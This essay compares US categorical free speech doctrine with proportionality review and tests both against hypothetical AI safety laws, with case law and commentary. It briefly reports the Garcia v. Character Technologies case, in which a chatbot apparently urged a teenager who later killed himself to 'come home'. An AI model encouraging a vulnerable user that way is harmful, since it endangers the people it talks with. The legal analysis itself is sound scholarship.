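# Proportionality Review and US Free Speech Doctrine as Tests for AI Safety Law

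## How the two methods of review work

Proportionality review and the categorical approach are two methods courts use to decide whether a law that restricts expression breaches a guarantee of free speech. American courts use the categorical approach, in which they sort a speech law by type, and the type determines how strictly they review it. The European Court of Human Rights and the constitutional courts of most other democracies, including Germany, Canada and South Africa, use some form of proportionality review. They check in steps whether a restriction has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, whether it is a suitable and necessary means to that aim, and whether its benefit justifies the harm it does.

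The difference matters for artificial intelligence because many safety rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) affect words and images. A legislature may forbid certain outputs, require models to decline certain requests, require a licence before launch, make developers publish their safety plans, or forbid them to release a model. A developer or user who objects to such a rule can bring a free speech claim, and the method of review determines how the judge assesses it.

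### The American method

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the ban to state and local governments. The text contains no exceptions and no test, so judges have supplied both. G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, describes the result in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as almost a flow chart. A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech or only conduct. If it regulates speech, the judge asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what someone says rather than when, where or how they say it. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, a test that governments seldom satisfy. If the law is content-neutral, the parties mostly argue about tailoring, which is how closely the law fits its purpose.

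The leading case on the content question is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, required permits for outdoor signs but exempted 23 kinds, each under its own rules. An "ideological" sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A "political" sign could be up to 32 square feet in election season. A sign directing people to a church service or similar event could be up to six square feet and stay up only from 12 hours before the event until an hour after it. The Good News Community Church owned no building and held services in different places, so it put out 15 to 20 small signs each weekend. The town cited the church twice, and its pastor, Clyde Reed, sued.

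The Supreme Court struck down Gilbert's rules. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is content-based when a speaker's subject or message determines whether the law applies. Under Gilbert's rules, an announcement of a book club on John Locke, a call to vote for one of Locke's followers and a statement of Locke's theory of government would each have faced a different limit. The town's innocent motives made no difference, because later officials could use the same rules to suppress speech they disliked. A law with neutral wording can also count as content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to content, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. The Court treats viewpoint discrimination, where the government takes sides within a topic, as the most serious form of content discrimination.

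The line between content-based and content-neutral rules is less clear than *Reed* suggests. *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) concerned a rule that distinguished signs for on-site businesses from signs for off-site ones. The Court classed the rule as content-neutral, although an inspector had to read a sign to apply it.

The test depends on how the judge classifies the law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate the content of speech and intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate its time, place or manner, but are less consistent with laws that mainly regulate non-expressive conduct and burden speech incidentally. For those laws, the Supreme Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis review, the most lenient of all. Intermediate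 scrutiny is itself a group of tests, and Valeska (2026) compares their formulas in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*. The main ones are as follows.

| Type of law | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based restriction on protected speech | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, narrow tailoring to it, and no less restrictive means of advancing it |
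| Law with only an incidental burden on speech | Intermediate scrutiny, general form | An important interest "unrelated to the suppression of free speech", and no burden on "substantially more speech than necessary" |
| Rule on conduct that carries a message, such as burning a draft card | Intermediate scrutiny, *O'Brien* form | An important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and an incidental restriction "no greater than is essential" to it |
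| Rule on time, place or manner | Intermediate scrutiny, *Ward* form | A content-neutral justification, narrow tailoring to a significant interest, and ample other channels for the message |
| Restriction on commercial speech that is neither false nor misleading | Intermediate scrutiny, *Central Hudson* form | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances and that a more limited restriction would not serve as well |
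| Compelled disclosure of, for instance, a charity's donors | Exacting scrutiny | A substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, and narrow tailoring |
| Law that restricts only unprotected speech | Rational basis review | A rational link to a legitimate interest |

*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much can depend on the level of scrutiny a court applies. Texas required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of a site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. A district judge reasoned that the law restricted adults' access to protected speech because of its content. He applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, since Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, treated the law as a rule about distributing obscene material to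 minors and lifted the injunction under rational basis review. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the burden on adults was incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, because that level doesn't require a state to use the least restrictive means. All three courts accepted that Texas had good reason to shield children from pornography, but they reached different results because they classified the law differently.

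According to the official summary of *Paxton*, strict scrutiny works only if almost every law subjected to it fails. The majority identified only one speech case in which a law had triggered strict scrutiny and passed, and that case was about support for foreign terrorist groups.

Some speech falls outside full protection altogether. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the case of a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor, four justices gave what has become the usual list of unprotected categories:

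- incitement, or advocacy "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it, in the words of *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a casebook supplement from Carolina Academic Press sets out
- true threats of violence
- fighting words, meaning face-to-face insults likely to provoke an immediate blow
- obscenity, a narrow class of sexual material without serious value
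- child pornography
- defamation
- fraud
- speech integral to criminal conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband
- speech that presents a grave and imminent threat which the government has the power to prevent, a heading under which the four justices thought restrictions hardest to sustain

The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) that legislatures cannot add to the list of unprotected categories by showing that a class of speech does more harm than good. A government that wants a new category must present persuasive evidence of a long tradition of regulating that speech. Colorado failed to do so in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which a counsellor who only talks with her clients challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. The state cited the licensing of medicine, but the first state bill to license counsellors dated from 1976, and licensing laws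 had traditionally regulated professionals' qualifications rather than their opinions. Even within an unprotected category, a government may face strict scrutiny if it punishes only one viewpoint.

*Chiles* also bears on the first question in the flow chart, whether a law regulates speech or conduct. Colorado called talk therapy a "treatment", but the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that a label cannot turn speech into conduct. The test is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, no matter how much conduct it regulates in other cases. The majority allowed lighter review when a state requires "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech, and when it regulates conduct in a way that incidentally burdens speech. In the second situation, the speech must be bound up with separately unlawful conduct, or the state's reasons must be unrelated to the message.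 For example, a state can enforce a ban on outdoor fires against someone who burns a flag, because the fire would be illegal even without the flag.

Whichever tier applies, American courts also presume that a prior restraint is invalid. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops expression before it happens, such as a licensing requirement or an injunction. Suspicion of such restraints goes back to English press licensing, which lapsed in 1695. To punish speech after publication, a prosecutor must persuade a court, but a censor can silence a speaker by withholding approval, and the public never learns what the speaker would have said. Courts do allow some permit requirements. Valeska recounts a 1941 decision that upheld parade permits because officials could consider only time, place and manner.

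### Proportionality, step by step

Proportionality began as a limit on the police. In the late nineteenth century, Prussian administrative courts held that an officer averting a danger could go no further than the danger required. After 1949 the Federal Constitutional Court of West Germany applied this limit to legislatures, although the new constitution did not mention it. An early landmark was the pharmacy judgment of 1958. Bavaria had refused a pharmacist a licence to open a shop, saying the area already had enough pharmacies. The court accepted that public health was an important aim but struck the restriction down, because the state could protect health by milder means than keeping qualified people out of the trade. The European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg later adopted the method, as did courts in Canada, Israel, South Africa and elsewhere.

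Gilbert's sign code again illustrates the steps in order. The court first asks whether the restriction has a legal basis, meaning an accessible rule clear enough for the pastor to foresee what it forbids. It then looks for a legitimate aim. Road safety qualifies, but the town's appearance might need more argument, depending on which aims the governing text allows. The third step, suitability, asks whether the rule contributes to the aim at all. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result in *Reed* but not the reasoning, observed that the town never explained how smaller signs would help travellers find their way. The fourth step, necessity, asks whether a measure less restrictive of speech would achieve as much, such as one generous size limit for every sign. The last step is balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense. Even if no milder rule works as well, the court weighs the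 gain in road safety against the loss to a church with no building and little money, for which roadside signs are the cheap way to reach people. Failure at any step is enough to defeat the law. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, later expressed the weighing in a formula.

Three treaty texts provide the basis for using the method in free expression law, and differences in their wording can matter. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Under its second paragraph, as the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises it, a restriction must be prescribed by law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The paragraph lists the permitted aims, including national security, public safety, the prevention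 of crime and the rights of others. It doesn't use the word "proportionality", but the Strasbourg court has interpreted it to require proportionality. The court asks whether a restriction meets a "pressing social need", whether it is proportionate to its aim and whether the state's reasons are relevant and sufficient. In practice, it often discusses suitability, necessity and balance together instead of following the separate steps of the German sequence.

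Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly requires limits on rights to be proportionate. A limit must also be "provided for by law", be necessary, and genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect others' rights. Whatever its benefits, it must respect the "essence" of the right. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so a court would test an EU-wide rule on AI against it.

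Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on expression for a shorter list of aims: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Restrictions must be "provided by law" and necessary. In General Comment 34 (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that a necessary restriction must be suited to protecting the interest at stake, be the least intrusive way to protect it, and be proportionate to it. The United States has been a party since 1992, but the Senate declared the relevant articles non-self-executing, so litigants cannot rely on them directly in American courts.

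How strictly a proportionality court reviews a law depends heavily on deference. The European Court of Human Rights calls the room for judgement it leaves to national authorities the margin of appreciation. The classic statement comes from *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned Britain's conviction of a publisher over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a frank chapter on sex. The court said that Article 10 covers even ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but upheld the conviction because Europe had no shared conception of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge what their society required. Three years later, in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom*, it left a much smaller margin and found that an injunction against a newspaper article on the drug thalidomide breached Article 10. The margin is narrow for political speech and wide where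 European states disagree about morals or religion. It was developed by an international court supervising sovereign states. National constitutional courts have their own approaches to deference, and the UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin for free expression.

### Classification and justification

An American judge does most of the analysis before weighing anything, by classifying the law. The judge asks whether it regulates speech, whether it is content-based, whether the speech falls into an unprotected category and whether the burden on speech is incidental. The answers determine the tier of scrutiny, which often goes a long way towards deciding the case before the court considers the government's reasons. A court applying proportionality spends little time on whether expression is involved, because almost any communication counts. (The European Court of Human Rights makes a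 narrow exception for abuse of rights, which it has applied to Holocaust denial.) The argument is then about whether the restriction is justified, given what the state wants to achieve, how well the law achieves it, what else would work, and what the speaker and the audience lose.

Justice Stephen Breyer voted against the town of Gilbert in *Reed*, but his separate opinion favored a test close to proportionality review. He listed ordinary rules that depend on content, including what a company must disclose to investors, the "Rx only" symbol on prescription drugs, seat-belt briefings on aircraft, and a New York law that makes petting zoos post signs recommending that visitors wash their hands. He argued that presuming all these rules unconstitutional would put judges in charge of routine regulation, while relaxing strict scrutiny so that the rules survived would weaken it where it was needed.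 He preferred to treat content discrimination mostly as a rule of thumb and to ask whether a law does harm to speech that is disproportionate to its objectives, given how serious the harm is, how important the objectives are, how far the law achieves them, and whether less restrictive means exist.

The two methods partly overlap. Intermediate scrutiny includes questions about fit and burden that a German judge would recognise, and the Strasbourg court uses rough categories when it protects political speech more strongly than advertising. The methods differ most in which stage of the argument a lawyer has to win.

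Whether AI output counts as protected speech is unsettled under both methods. The Council of Europe noted in December 2025 that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on generative AI, and that lawyers still debated whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. It suggested considering, among other things, how far a person directed the output and how far the output departs from what that person intended. Under proportionality review, these factors can affect the weight given to the speech interest at the end of the analysis, while under US doctrine they first bear on whether there is any protected speech at all.

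### An example statute

An invented statute with five clauses, one for each kind of AI safety rule, gives both methods the same material.

1. An output control: no one may use an AI model, or offer one, to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. It resembles the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images, computer-made ones included.
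2. A refusal duty: developers must build their models to decline requests for instructions for mass-casualty weapons. Its nearest federal relative, section 842(p) of title 18, punishes people who teach weapon-making with the intent, or the knowledge, that it will serve a crime.
3. A licence: a developer needs a regulator's approval before it deploys a frontier model. China's interim measures of 2023 similarly require a security assessment of generative AI services that can influence public opinion.
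4. A disclosure duty: developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, imposes both duties on large frontier developers.
5. A release limit: no developer may release the weights of a model that fails a prescribed safety test. The closest model is a bill, California's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; the governor vetoed it in 2024.

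An American judge would first note that the output control applies because of what an image shows, which suggests that it is content-based. The judge would then ask whether the images fall into an unprotected category, most obviously obscenity or defamation. A proportionality court would accept that images are expression and ask whether "sexual" and "real person" are clear enough for a developer to know what to block. It would identify the aim as protecting the rights of others, which Article 10(2) lists.

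In an American case about the refusal duty, the government would probably call the clause a rule of product design. After *Chiles*, that label will not settle the question, so the judge would ask whether the clause, as applied, regulates speech, and then whether weapon instructions are so closely tied to a crime that lighter review applies. The incitement category is a poor starting point because it requires imminence. A proportionality court would readily accept public safety as the aim, and the early dispute would be about suitability, meaning how much a model's refusal achieves if the same instructions are available elsewhere. The Council of Europe cites refusing to give weapon instructions as an example of the filtering that developers do, but warns that filters without proportionate design can become censorship.

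The licence triggers the US presumption against prior restraint if it applies to expression. An American court would therefore have to decide whether deploying a model is more like publishing a book or selling a medicine, and how much discretion the regulator has. Article 10 expressly lets states license broadcasting, television and cinema enterprises but does not mention AI developers, so a European court would require the state to justify the licence as a restriction. It would first check whether the law states the grounds for refusal. The Strasbourg court does not forbid prior restraints outright, but it gives them its most careful scrutiny.

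US law would treat the disclosure duty as compelled speech, since the clause makes a company say things it might prefer not to say. The judge would ask whether a safety framework is factual and noncontroversial information in commercial speech, or requires the company to take a position on contested risks. A proportionality court would more readily accept that the clause serves public safety. It would ask whether a confidential report to the regulator would work as well as publication, and it might answer differently for frameworks and for incident reports.

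The release limit is the hardest to classify. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code to run them, make up a working model. No one reads them for their message, yet researchers publish and study them. An American court would have to decide whether weights are speech before asking whether a failed safety test is a fact about the weights' content or about what the model does. A European court could assume, without deciding, that releasing weights imparts information, and then ask who sets the safety test, whether the law defines failure, and what evidence links failure to harm.

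## The case for keeping categorical rules

Defenders of the categorical approach object mainly to the balancing step of proportionality review. They think judges are least reliable at balancing in the most important cases, because a judge weighing a public danger against an unpopular speaker has usually read the same news as the legislators who passed the law and may share their alarm. The leading judicial statement of this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about dogfighting videos.

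### Why the Supreme Court refused to balance in *Stevens*

In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. Its main target was "crush videos", films for sexual fetishists in which women slowly crush small animals to death. According to a Cato Institute article on *United States v. Stevens*, the Senate passed the law by unanimous consent and the House by 372 votes to 42. Prosecutors then used it against Robert Stevens, who sold films of pit bulls fighting each other and hunting wild boar, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

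The government claimed that such films fell outside the First Amendment, in a brief signed by Elena Kagan, then Solicitor General and later a justice. It asked the Court to identify unprotected speech through "a categorical balancing of the value of the speech against its societal costs". Eight of the nine justices refused. Chief Justice John Roberts called the proposal "startling and dangerous". He reasoned that the First Amendment reflects the American people's judgment that the benefits of restraining the government outweigh the costs, so officials cannot reopen the question whenever some speech seems worthless.

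Balancing had a respectable history. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *United States v. Stevens* (2010) opens with an author who argued after the First World War that the law should balance public safety against the search for truth. The Supreme Court had often described unprotected speech as having so little value that the social interest in order and morality outweighed it. Roberts answered that such phrases described existing categories and were not a method for creating new ones. The hardest precedent for him was *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Court had discussed competing interests before placing child pornography outside the First Amendment. He explained *Ferber* by the images' link to a crime, since producers abuse children to make them.

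The Court then examined what the 1999 law covered. It applied to any image of someone intentionally wounding or killing an animal, if the act was illegal where the sale took place. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so a shop there could commit a crime by selling an ordinary hunting magazine. Hunting magazines sold about $135 million a year, compared with about $1 million for crush videos. The law exempted works of "serious" value, but Roberts noted that most of what people say to one another has no serious value and the First Amendment still protects it. The government also promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty. Roberts replied that the First Amendment "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige." As evidence, he cited the executive's statement when the law passed that it would apply only to depictions of cruelty designed to appeal to a sexual interest, and dogfighting films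 are not designed for that.

In *Stevens*, the government wanted to weigh the value of speech to decide whether the First Amendment applied at all. Proportionality review leaves the weighing until last, so the Court's refusal to balance in that case does not reject proportionality review itself. A European court might well have struck down the same law at the necessity stage because it covered hunting magazines. Defenders of categories see the case as a broader reason to distrust whoever does the weighing. Four justices repeated the refusal to balance in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), and the Cato Institute's *Court Ruling About Free Speech, Not Animal Cruelty* described weighing value against social cost as "simply not the way Americans view the First Amendment".

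### Rules for the worst periods

The law professor Vincent Blasi offered a theory for this distrust in *The Pathological Perspective and the First Amendment* (1985). He argued that the speech, press and assembly clauses serve mainly to preserve liberties, while other parts of the Constitution may matter more for promoting social change. He concluded that judges should design free speech doctrine for "pathological" periods, when intolerance of dissent is widespread and governments are most able to suppress it. On this view, a rule that gives poor results in normal times may still be the better choice if it continues to protect speech in pathological periods.

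In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson used Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a court discounts the gravity of a feared evil by its improbability and asks whether the result justifies the restriction on speech. Defenders of categorical rules fear this kind of balancing because even a remote chance of a grave enough evil can outweigh the speech. The same formula would favour a government that restricted AI to prevent a catastrophe, since the feared harm is enormous and no one can state its probability with confidence. *Brandenburg* later ruled out this reasoning for advocacy by requiring that the feared harm be imminent.

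But *Dennis* also counts against Blasi's conclusion. The Court already had a speech-protective test, "clear and present danger", and Vinson reinterpreted it. G.S. Hans argues that today's rules are malleable too. Blasi's case therefore depends on the claim that frightened judges find it harder to get around a fixed rule than to skew a balancing test.

James Weinstein, another American law professor, worries about ordinary times as well. *US Formalism and EU Proportionality Alternative* (2020), a chapter in a book that favours contextual balancing, reports his concern that balancing could admit "ideological bias" and weaken the protection against content regulation. A judge who balances must estimate how much the speech is worth. A judge who thinks an idea foolish or wicked will give it little value, and may not notice that politics has affected the estimate. A rule against content discrimination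 gives the judge fewer occasions to make that estimate.

### The argument applied to AI

Corbin Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the technology think tank TechFreedom, starts with the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books in his stock, because he would then sell only books he had checked, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold concludes that people have a right to read what a language model produces, even if no human chose the words, and that a state cannot evade this right by pressuring the developer. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also rely on listener rights.

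Barthold then argues that developers have rights of their own. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a social media company's choices about what to show, label or remove as protected editing. He thinks the same protection covers a developer's choices about training data, a model's objectives and what the model won't say. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse Nazis and Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google for the opinions they saw in the pictures, and Google changed the system. Barthold answers the objection that chatbots are products, which states may regulate for safety, by noting that books are products too.

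He compares the present alarm to earlier ones over dime novels, films, comic books and video games, each of which prompted calls for censorship. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech advocacy group, makes a similar point about AI law. In *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), FIRE noted that legislators in at least 45 states had introduced AI bills that year, and warned that fear of a new technology leads to unconstitutional rules. It recalled that Congress nearly hobbled the early internet with a law meant to keep "indecent" material from children, but the Supreme Court struck down much of it.

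FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) applies this position to the bills before state legislatures. FIRE regards AI as a communication tool, like a camera or a printing press, and thinks the person who uses it to commit fraud or defamation should be liable. It objects most broadly to bills that make developers liable for what third parties do with their tools. Under such bills, developers could protect themselves by blocking lawful answers or limiting what a model can do.

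These arguments mostly concern what models say. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Lawfare, 2024), Michel Paradis makes the more ambitious claim that a language model is itself pure speech. He separates the algorithms that run an AI system from the model weights they run on. Algorithms are instructions for doing something, and appeals courts have usually applied *O'Brien*'s intermediate scrutiny to rules on instructions. Weights are data that represent a large body of human writing. Paradis reasons that if the writing is speech and selecting it is editing, then the compilation deserves at least as much protection as its parts. He concludes that strict scrutiny should apply to laws that target the size, development or dissemination of language models.

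Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that model weights are not expression, because machines create them and no one can read them. Paradis replies that a compact disc is also unreadable without a decoder, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He partly acknowledges a weakness in the disc analogy, which is that a disc reproduces a particular recording, while a model can generate countless texts that are not in its training data, including ones that contradict each other. He answers that existing doctrine does not require a discrete message for protection, since music is fully protected without one.

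### What the defenders would still let governments do

None of these writers thinks AI is beyond regulation, although they draw the line in different places.

| Position | Rules it accepts, at least in principle | Rules it would reject or subject to strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Barthold | Rules on data practices, cybersecurity and energy use; bans on false claims that a chatbot holds a professional licence; limits on sexually explicit chats with minors | Bans on expert advice from chatbots; bans on companion chatbots for minors; hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human |
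| FIRE | Existing law on fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference; narrow new laws on unlawful conduct where real gaps exist | Compulsory labels on lawful AI content; age checks; bans on training chatbots to give emotional support |
| Paradis | Bans on generating instructions for illegal drugs, tax evasion or murder for hire; some rules on algorithms; libel, obscenity and intellectual property law | Laws aimed at the size, development or dissemination of language models |

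Paradis and Barthold would disagree about the refusal duty in the example statute. Paradis's concession about criminal instructions would extend naturally to instructions for mass-casualty weapons. Barthold is warier of laws that force models to refuse. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and he thinks that part might survive strict scrutiny. But he also reads the law as pushing developers to end the conversation, which he calls censorship. He says the state should require the referral without stopping the model from responding. He mentions weapon-building only as something developers choose to block.

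Barthold deals with catastrophic AI in a footnote. He considers a superhuman system that wants to harm people too speculative to guide the law, and adds that a more powerful government would give such a system a better means of causing harm. This does not address the more ordinary danger behind the refusal duty, which is that a person who wants to kill many people asks a model for help.

### Protections that proportionality might weaken

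Viewpoint neutrality matters to Barthold because a government that controls AI output could choose which opinions millions of people hear. He cites a 2025 executive order that requires models used by federal agencies to avoid "ideological dogmas such as DEI". He thinks the order may be lawful, since it concerns the government's own tools, but asks readers to imagine a president they dislike imposing such terms on every model. In the United States, a challenger who shows that a law punishes one viewpoint has almost won. Courts that use proportionality review have no comparable rule. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), for example, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a politician's conviction for anti-immigrant leaflets that American law would very probably protect.

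The presumption against prior restraint gives a similar advantage to anyone who challenges a licensing requirement. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a union leader who had addressed Texas workers without the permit that state law required for recruiting. A court applying proportionality review could approve a licensing requirement for AI models if the evidence of danger was strong enough, and defenders of categorical rules expect such evidence to look strongest during a scare.

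Defenders of categorical rules also value predictability. A publisher can learn in advance what counts as defamation or incitement, but cannot know how a court will later weigh an article's worth. This is harder for a developer whose model writes millions of answers a day, although how far the uncertainty makes developers too cautious is an empirical question. But categories are not always predictable. In *Paxton*, three courts applied three different levels of scrutiny to the same law.

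The last protection is the burden of proof. In *Stevens*, the Court presumed that a content-based law was invalid and required the government to rebut the presumption. A proportionality court also requires the state to give reasons, but how good they must be depends partly on the margin of appreciation. Defenders of categorical rules want the burden to stay the same even in the year after an attack or a scandal.

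### New harms and old categories

A model that guides a stranger through making a biological weapon has no close precedent in the history of speech regulation. A test that looks for a long tradition may leave a government with no category for such a new danger. Some critics also doubt that the Court applies the test consistently. *Animal Porn and Constitution* (2010), a post on the law blog Balkinization, calls *Stevens*'s explanation of earlier exceptions circular, because the Court relies on history except where it has balanced interests. Steven Shiffrin, a Cornell law professor, notes in *Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing, and New Categories* that copyright violations, perjury and many other kinds of speech also lack protection.

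Defenders can reply that categorical rules leave more room for regulation than critics allow. Roberts accepted that there might be historically unprotected categories that courts had not yet identified. FIRE points to existing crimes, and Paradis observes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. A refusal duty limited to mass-casualty weapons would be a strong candidate to survive it, because no court would doubt that the interest is compelling, and the dispute would be over whether a less restrictive measure could work.

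The replies are less convincing for catastrophic harm than for fraud or defamation. Prosecution does little good if thousands of people have already died. Strict scrutiny is also an uncertain remedy, since few speech laws have survived it.

### The temptation to deny that something is speech

If strict scrutiny almost always defeats a law, a judge who thinks a claim deserves a hearing has a reason to find that no speech is involved. Critics can point to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager had formed an attachment to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and killed himself after it urged him to "come home". His mother sued, and the defendants sought dismissal on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". A court that finds no speech gives the speaker no protection,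 whereas a court applying proportionality would at least consider whether milder measures were available. But the *Garcia* ruling was preliminary, the case later settled, and nothing in the ruling proves that the strength of American rules influenced the judge.

Blasi's premise creates another problem for the AI versions of the argument. A doctrine can survive a panic only if judges remain loyal to it, and some judges may begin to doubt the strictest test if they have to apply it to a file of numbers that few people think of as speech.

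Barthold thinks Conway was wrong to look for a human "expressive choice" behind each output, because no workable line can be drawn that way. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and the First Amendment would still protect a newspaper editor who chose an article by tossing a coin. Barthold also suggests that courts could hear the strongest claims without denying First Amendment coverage. A plaintiff might succeed by proving that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, although Barthold would set a high bar for that proof.

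## The case for proportionality review

Supporters of proportionality review want a court to acknowledge that a law restricts speech, then ask openly whether its benefits justify the harm to speech. They think American judges already weigh speech against other interests, but do it while deciding which category a case belongs in, so no one can check their reasoning. Justice Stephen Breyer developed the best-known American version of the method and explained it most fully in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

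### Breyer's four questions

At a California water board meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. He was lying, and the Stolen Valor Act made the lie about the medal a crime. Six justices voted to strike down the law but disagreed about why. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues applied strict scrutiny and found that a public database of medal winners would protect the honour with less damage to speech. Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, which he equated with proportionality. *The Right to Lie* (2012), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, points out that Kennedy had no majority without them.

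Breyer used the four questions he would repeat in *Reed*, about a law's objectives, effectiveness, alternatives and harm to speech. He wrote that the US Supreme Court, whatever it called the test, had often decided whether a law's harm to speech was "out of proportion to its justifications". The Stolen Valor Act had an important aim, but it covered lies told at home or at a party, where they do little damage, and it let prosecutors pick on people they disliked. Congress could have required proof that a lie caused specific harm. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that punishes lying about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

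Breyer meant his proportionality test for laws that courts should neither strike down nor uphold almost automatically. He accepted that strict scrutiny often suits laws against false statements about philosophy, religion, history or the arts. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *United States v. Alvarez* proposed a similar compromise, in which judges would consider the harm that speech causes instead of relying entirely on traditional categories.

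In *Justice Breyer's Balanced Reasoning on Free Speech* (2023), the law professor Alexander Tsesis traces the method through Breyer's other opinions. *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned the broadcast of a phone call that an unknown person had illegally recorded. Breyer saw speech interests on both sides, because people talk less freely on the phone if anyone may broadcast the call. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the majority struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacy records for drug marketing. Breyer dissented because he thought the law's effect on speech was "indirect, incidental, and entirely commercial".

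### Reasons that others can check

Tsesis argues that the categorical approach leaves too much unexplained. Laws on workplace harassment, copyright and antitrust all restrict speech, and courts seldom treat them as free speech problems, yet the Supreme Court struck down the Vermont privacy law. A judge who answers Breyer's questions must say how much each interest counts and why, so a higher court can find any mistake. Vicki Jackson, a Harvard law professor, sees the same benefit across constitutional law. In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), she argues that the method would help American courts protect rights and support democratic self-government, citing prison sentences among her examples.

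Two Canadian cases show how proportionality review can make a government justify its restrictions on speech. In *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising by five votes to four. The government had produced no evidence that a partial ban would work less well, and had refused to disclose its own study of the alternatives. Parliament then passed a narrower law that still allowed some factual advertising to adults, and in 2007 the court upheld it unanimously. Supporters of proportionality would like the same exchange over AI, with legislators narrowing a rule after a court explains where it goes too far. Strict scrutiny can also send a legislature back to draft a narrower law, as Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* did, but the second law is more likely to survive under proportionality review.

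Jamal Greene, a Columbia law professor, objects to the all-or-nothing way American courts treat rights. His *Rights as Trumps?* (2018) contrasts two approaches to conflicts between rights. Under the first, a right is absolute except in unusual circumstances, so a judge who recognises the right has nearly decided the case. Under the second, which Greene prefers, governments may ordinarily limit rights, and the judge looks closely at the facts to decide whether a particular limit is justified. According to *Which Rights Are We Mediating*, the Federalist Society's review of his later book, he wants judges to ask which other rights a claim conflicts with. The dispute in *Garcia* over whether a chatbot's words are speech fits his description of the all-or-nothing approach.

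*Proportionality in the Age of Populism* replies to Greene that proportionality may not be the best doctrine for American courts.

In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, G.S. Hans argues instead that the Supreme Court has already abandoned its commitment to rules without admitting it, so the choice is between hidden and open discretion. In *Paxton*, the age-verification case, the majority distinguished a 2004 decision against a similar federal law by saying that Texas only burdened adults' access and did not ban it. But the Court had said in 2000 that calling a restriction a burden does not entitle the government to special leniency.

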